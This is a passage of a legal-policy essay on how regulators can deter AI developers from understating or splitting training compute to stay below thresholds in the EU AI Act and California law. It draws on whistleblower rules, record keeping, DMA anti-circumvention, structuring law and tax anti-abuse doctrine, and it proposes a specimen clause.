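Disagreeing with the guidelines is riskier. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could be fined even though its lawyers had advised it that its conduct was legal. If the court took the same approach to the AI Act, the first developer's honesty might reduce its fine but not remove it. It would be safer to notify the Commission and object at the same time. But the objection procedure in Article 52 covers whether a model presents systemic risks, so the developer would have to argue separately about how to count compute.

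SB 53 is more lenient, because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

### Employees who report

An employee may be the regulator's best chance of discovering a false figure, because outside checks are too imprecise to catch a small understatement. Suppose 20 people know the true total and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

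1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% in one year

Over five years, the chance of a report rises to 63%. Both figures are far above the 6.7% in the table, although a report only starts a case. The 1% is an assumption, and the true rate could be higher or lower, depending partly on legal protection.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects employees and contractors who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool, with measures to keep submissions confidential, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

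SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees if they win. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the compute logs may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also protects reports only to certain recipients, such as the Attorney General, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but not the European Commission. An engineer in San Francisco who told the Commission's AI Office about a false compute figure might therefore have no protection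 from dismissal under either California or EU law. This is a serious gap, because most of the leading developers are American.

### Records

Whether regulators can act on a report depends on what records still exist. A provider outside the EU must have its EU representative keep a copy of the model's technical documentation, which covers training compute and energy use, for ten years after the model reaches the market.

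This documentation is only a summary, and the Act doesn't expressly require providers to keep the underlying job logs. If a provider deletes them, the Commission may only be able to check the provider's compute figure against the provider's own description of how it was calculated. A simple fix would be to require providers to keep the logs for at least as long as the Commission can impose a fine.

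Open-source models below the threshold are exempt from technical documentation, which makes this worse. A provider that falsely claims the exemption also has an excuse for not having the documents that would disprove the claim. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but it has no rule on compute logs.

### Whether heavy fines discourage candour

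Heavy fines could make developers less willing to admit mistakes. A developer that hasn't started training can avoid a fine by notifying on time, so a heavier fine gives it more reason to do so. But a developer that discovers in June that its model crossed the threshold in January is already late, and notifying the Commission gives it evidence against the developer.

Suppose this developer faces a fine of €300 million if the Commission finds the model, and thinks the chance of that is 10%. Staying silent has an expected cost of €30 million, so confessing is cheaper only if the fine for late notification is below that, a discount of more than 90%. Doubling both fines wouldn't change which option is cheaper, because the expected cost of each would double. The choice depends on how large the discount for confessing is compared with the chance of being caught.

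EU competition law solves a similar problem by promising immunity from fines to the first member of a cartel that confesses and provides good evidence. The AI Act has no such programme. When setting a fine, the Commission can consider the infringement's gravity and duration, and commitments made under the EU's voluntary code of practice. A developer that came forward quickly could therefore hope for a lower fine, but it couldn't know in advance how much lower.

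The European Commission promised that, for the first year, it would treat companies that had signed the code as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet carried out every commitment. That promise ended in August 2026. A permanent version for late notifications could offer a fixed discount on fines to providers that come forward before the AI Office contacts them, hand over their logs and comply at once. It would have to exclude providers that had deliberately hidden a model. Otherwise, developers could stay silent for as long as that benefited them and confess just before they expected to be caught.

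## Legal clauses against avoidance

Penalties can deter a developer from hiding its training compute, but a developer that openly arranges its training to stay below the threshold may not be breaking any rule. Lawmakers in other fields have written clauses against this kind of avoidance. The closest model for a compute threshold is the clause in the EU's Digital Markets Act that bars companies from splitting up a service to stay below the Act's size thresholds.

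### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union adopted the Digital Markets Act in 2022 to regulate the companies that run the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes a financial test and has, for three years, run a service such as an app store with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Gatekeepers have extra duties, such as letting sellers on their platforms offer lower prices elsewhere.

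A company whose marketplace has 60 million users could try to get under the user threshold by splitting it into two websites with 30 million users each. Article 13(1) of the EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits companies from using contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" a service "in order to circumvent" the thresholds. If a company does this anyway, the European Commission can still designate it as a gatekeeper, which gives it the duties it tried to avoid. The article doesn't set a fine for the split itself. Article 13(2) lets the Commission demand any information it needs when it suspects such a split.

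The words "in order to" mean that the Commission has to show the company's purpose to prove a breach. This could be difficult, because a company can usually find a business reason for running two websites. But the Commission can often get the same result without the clause. An annex to the Act bars companies from treating similar services as distinct mainly because they have different web addresses or serve different places. The two marketplaces would probably count as one, whatever their owner intended.

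The European Commission took this approach with Apple, which argued in 2023 that it ran five separate app stores, for iPhones, iPads, Mac computers, Apple TVs and Apple Watches, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. In the decision that made Apple a gatekeeper, *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), the Commission cited Article 13(1) but didn't accuse Apple of splitting anything to avoid the rules. It treated the stores as one service because developers and customers used all of them for the same purpose, distributing apps. It also pointed out that the stores shared review guidelines, developer agreements and customer accounts.

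Apple challenged this in the EU General Court and lost in July 2026. *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) relied mainly on the Act's definition of an app store, which doesn't depend on the device. The court added that, to ensure companies don't try to circumvent the Act, the Commission may consider every relevant factor that shows several services are really one. It used Article 13 to support considering a broad range of evidence, and did not find that Apple had meant to avoid the Act. The Commission does not yet appear to have found a breach of Article 13(1) itself in any case.

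The result was different for Apple's operating systems. The Act defines an operating system by the hardware or software it controls, so the European Commission treated the iPad's system, iPadOS, as separate from the iPhone's. That left iPadOS below the thresholds. As LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) describes, the Commission opened an investigation into whether to designate it anyway. It added iPadOS to Apple's designation nearly eight months later, in April 2024. In both cases, the Act's definitions mattered more than its clause against circumvention.

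### Splitting cash deposits in the United States

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer could avoid the report by dividing a large sum into smaller ones, so Congress made this a crime, even if the money was legally obtained. The offence, called structuring, applies only if the customer split the transaction to avoid the report.

As Pomeroy-Murphy recounts in the case summary *Ratzlaf v. United States*, Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that both it and banks had to report cash dealings over $10,000. He then went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each.

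Ratzlaf's purpose was obvious, but a majority of the US Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). The law at the time punished only "willful" violations, and the government hadn't proved that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. The court observed that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper, for example, might make two $9,500 deposits a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit.

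Congress deleted the willfulness requirement in direct response to this result, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*. The change took effect on 23 September 1994, according to the department's *Structuring*. Prosecutors still have to prove that the customer knew about the reporting rule and split the cash to avoid it, but they no longer have to prove that the customer knew splitting was a crime.

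A similar ban for training compute would remove one problem of proof, because every large developer knows about the thresholds. But it would be harder to prove that a developer meant to avoid them than it was to prove Ratzlaf's purpose. Few people have a good reason to visit several banks in a day for cheques just under $10,000, but a developer may have many reasons to train a model in stages.

### Tax arrangements without a real commercial purpose

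Tax law has broader rules, because governments can't predict every scheme. Under a 2016 EU directive, member states must ignore arrangements that companies make mainly or partly to gain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. This applies only if the arrangement has no valid commercial reason that reflects economic reality.

The EU's Court of Justice had developed a similar rule for value-added tax in the *Halifax* case of 2006. Halifax, a British bank, was building call centres and could normally recover less than 5% of the tax on the work. It routed the contracts through subsidiaries to try to recover all of the tax. The court held that such a scheme is abusive only if the tax advantage is contrary to the purpose of the rules and objective factors show that gaining it was the essential aim. Those factors can include the links between the companies and the artificial nature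 of the transactions, so the authorities don't have to prove what anyone was thinking. The court left it to a British tribunal to apply the test to Halifax.

If the authorities find abuse, they tax the company as if it had never made the arrangement. But the court also said they can't impose a penalty unless the law clearly provides for one. Fair notice matters less if a company only has to pay the tax it would otherwise have owed.

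British VAT law also has a specific rule against splitting a business. Suppose a couple run a pub as two businesses, with £60,000 in sales from the bar and £60,000 from the kitchen, so that neither reaches the £90,000 threshold for registration. If the separation is artificial, the tax authority can order them to register as one business, though not retroactively. Until 1997, the authority also had to show that avoiding the tax was a main reason for the separation. Parliament dropped this purpose test, and the authority now looks at the financial, economic and organisational links between the businesses.

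The principle behind *Halifax* also applies outside tax. In 2000 the Court of Justice applied it to a company that sought an export subsidy for potato products it sent to Switzerland and then brought straight back. The Commission might therefore be able to use the principle against a developer that abuses the compute threshold, even though the AI Act doesn't mention the principle. No court has yet decided whether the Commission can do this.

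### What AI laws contain

The AI Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws have no express clause against arrangements meant to keep a model below their compute thresholds. Some of their definitions of affiliates and groups make avoidance harder but don't give authorities a general power to disregard such arrangements.

The AI Act does have a narrower clause in Article 80, under which a provider can be fined if it wrongly classified an AI system as not high-risk "in order to circumvent" the rules for high-risk systems. The EU's legislators thus wrote a purpose test for circumvention, but didn't extend it to the threshold for general-purpose models. The US Treasury's restrictions on investment in China, which include a threshold of 10^25 operations, also prohibit evasion, but they apply to American investors and not to developers as such.

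The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, included a clause on corporate structure. It would have required courts to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if the companies had designed their structure to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability, and if that structure obstructed the recovery of penalties or damages.

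This clause would have helped if a group had put its AI lab in a subsidiary with no money. But it dealt with who pays after a violation, and didn't add together the compute of affiliated companies. Pistillo and colleagues note that the bill also had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of more than $10 million. That threshold applied only if the original model was already covered, so a group could have avoided it by keeping the first stage of training below the main threshold.

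The EU relies instead on the Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria, which include the model's parameters, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The Act presumes a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. The Commission doesn't have to show that the developer stayed below the threshold on purpose.

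The European Commission's power to designate providers makes avoidance less reliable, but this power has two weaknesses. The first is that it can take effect late. According to the Commission, a designated provider has the extra duties only once it learns of the decision, so a developer designated a year after release has had a year without them.

The other weakness is that the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. A model trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP may be well behind models trained with ten or fifty times as much. The Commission could designate it if it had enough users or an unusually effective training method, but probably not just because its developer had cut training compute by 3% to stay below the threshold. The Commission doesn't appear to have designated any model below the threshold.

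### Three affiliates and one model

Suppose a parent company owns companies A, B and C. A trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, B trains it further with another 4 × 10^24, and C adds the same amount again before selling it. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but no single company used more than 10^25. The EU would probably catch this group already, because its rules treat a model's training stages as part of one lifecycle. To compare the legal designs, imagine a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that doesn't say how to count stages or affiliates.

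| Design | What the authority must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | The stages belong to one model, or the group split them to stay below the threshold | The extra duties apply |
| Structuring ban | Those responsible knew about the threshold and split the training to avoid it | Punishment |
| Tax anti-abuse rule | The split defeats the threshold's purpose and has no real commercial reason | The authority ignores the split, and the duties apply |
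| SB 1047's clause | The group's structure was meant to avoid liability and would prevent payment | The companies share liability, but their compute stays separate |
| EU designation | The finished model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact | The duties apply once the provider learns of the decision |

If the parent had emailed an instruction to "keep each company under 10^25", the first three designs would probably all work. But the parent might have bought B and C years before the law existed, and each might have its own data centre and specialise in a different stage of training. The structuring ban and the tax rule would then probably fail, because the group would have a genuine reason to divide the work. The first design could still succeed, because the three companies passed the same parameters from one to the next, which is stronger evidence of a single product than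 Apple's shared developer agreements were.

When a corporate group divides a model's training among its affiliates, its reason for doing so doesn't change the finished model or its risks. The law should therefore add up the affiliates' compute whatever the reason. A purpose test is more useful for arrangements that lawmakers didn't foresee.

### A specimen clause

A clause that combines these ideas could read:

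1. A model's training compute includes the computation used at every stage of its training by the developer, its affiliates (including joint ventures) and anyone acting for them.
2. The regulator may also count computation that contributed to the model but that the ordinary rules leave out because of a step the developer took. It may do so only if objective evidence shows that a main purpose of the step was to keep the model at or below the threshold.
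3. Paragraph 2 does not apply if the developer would have taken the same step without the threshold. A developer may always train a smaller model, stop training early or use a more efficient method, even if it does so to stay below the threshold.
4. The regulator must give the developer its reasons and 30 days to reply before it decides under paragraph 2. The resulting duties begin when the developer receives the decision. The regulator may fine the developer for the earlier period only if the developer concealed the step.

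Paragraph 1 resolves the case of the three affiliates by counting their compute together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator doesn't need to read internal emails to apply it. The paragraph also covers a lab that two companies own equally, which might have no affiliates under the US state laws. It is meant to supplement the existing counting rules, including the Commission's rule that a developer must count the compute used to produce any parameters it starts from.

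The most important test case is a developer that cuts its planned training run from 1.05 × 10^25 to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and whose managers write that they are doing so to avoid the EU's extra duties. Their purpose is clear, but the regulator has no compute to add to the total, because nobody performed the other 8 × 10^23 operations. Paragraph 3 explicitly allows this cut. A carelessly drafted ban on "arranging training in order to stay below the threshold" would have made it illegal, and developers could no longer have relied on the threshold to know what they were free to do.

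Paragraph 2 covers cases like the earlier worked example, where the developer could apparently avoid counting the compute for its private synthetic data by publishing the data. If the developer's records showed that it published mainly for this reason, the regulator could add the compute back, raising the total from 9.2 × 10^24 to 11.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that had always published its datasets could use that history to show that it would have published this one even without the threshold.

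A purpose test is harder to apply to distillation. Developers often distil models to make them cheaper to run, so most could rely on paragraph 3 to keep the teacher's training out of the count. But a developer might want both to save money and to avoid the threshold, and its records might not show which reason was decisive. Lawmakers who think distillation is a serious gap should write a specific rule for it instead of leaving it to this test.

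The clause would also have little effect on unconnected companies. If A publishes a model and B later trains it further without any agreement between them, neither has acted to divide the work. Other rules would have to determine whether B should count A's compute. This limit seems right, since a clause against avoidance shouldn't treat companies as partners just because one used the other's work.

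### Precise rules and broad standards

A precise rule lets a developer work out its legal position before it spends millions of dollars on training. It is also cheaper to enforce, because the regulator only has to check a calculation. The General Court valued this certainty in the Apple case, saying that companies need to be able to use the Act's annex to calculate their user numbers, and that they would lose that certainty if the Commission used different criteria to decide which services belong together.

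Companies can design around precise rules, as Nvidia did when it built the H20 to fit just below the published export limits. Franck and Peitz (2023), in *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge*, describe the same problem with online platforms. Each time a regulator prohibits one practice, a company has a reason to find another with the same effect, and new legislation takes time. They suggest that regulators judge a practice by whether it produces the outcome the rule was meant to prevent.

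Franck and Peitz's proposal concerns gatekeepers' duties after designation, and it wouldn't work well by itself for a compute threshold. A model trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP has almost the same effects as one trained with 1.05 × 10^25, so a regulator that looked only at effects would have to treat them alike. It could then make the same argument about a model at 9.0 × 10^24, and so on, until the threshold disappeared. Franck and Peitz themselves wouldn't use the general ban on circumvention against a company that completely redesigns its business model, even if the effects were similar.

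Broad standards are also expensive for honest companies. A start-up just below the threshold might pay lawyers to check that an ordinary contract wouldn't look like avoidance, or turn down a useful partnership because it wasn't sure. Large developers can absorb these costs more easily, so the standard could be hardest on the small companies that the threshold is supposed to spare.

This is why the specimen clause uses a precise rule for affiliates and stages, which are the easiest parts of training to divide, and a standard only for what remains. The rule and the standard also have different consequences. A developer that loses an argument over purpose takes on the extra duties from then on, as the owners of the pub did, and can be fined for past conduct only if it hid what it did. Some developers will therefore avoid the duties for a few months, as they can under the EU's designation power.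 That seems better than punishing companies under a test whose result they couldn't have predicted.

Regulators could reduce the uncertainty further by giving advice in advance. Under Article 8 of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission whether its planned measures would comply with some of its duties, though the Commission can decline to answer. A developer could similarly describe a joint project before training begins and ask whose compute will count. To be useful, the answer would have to come within weeks and bind the regulator if the developer described the facts correctly.
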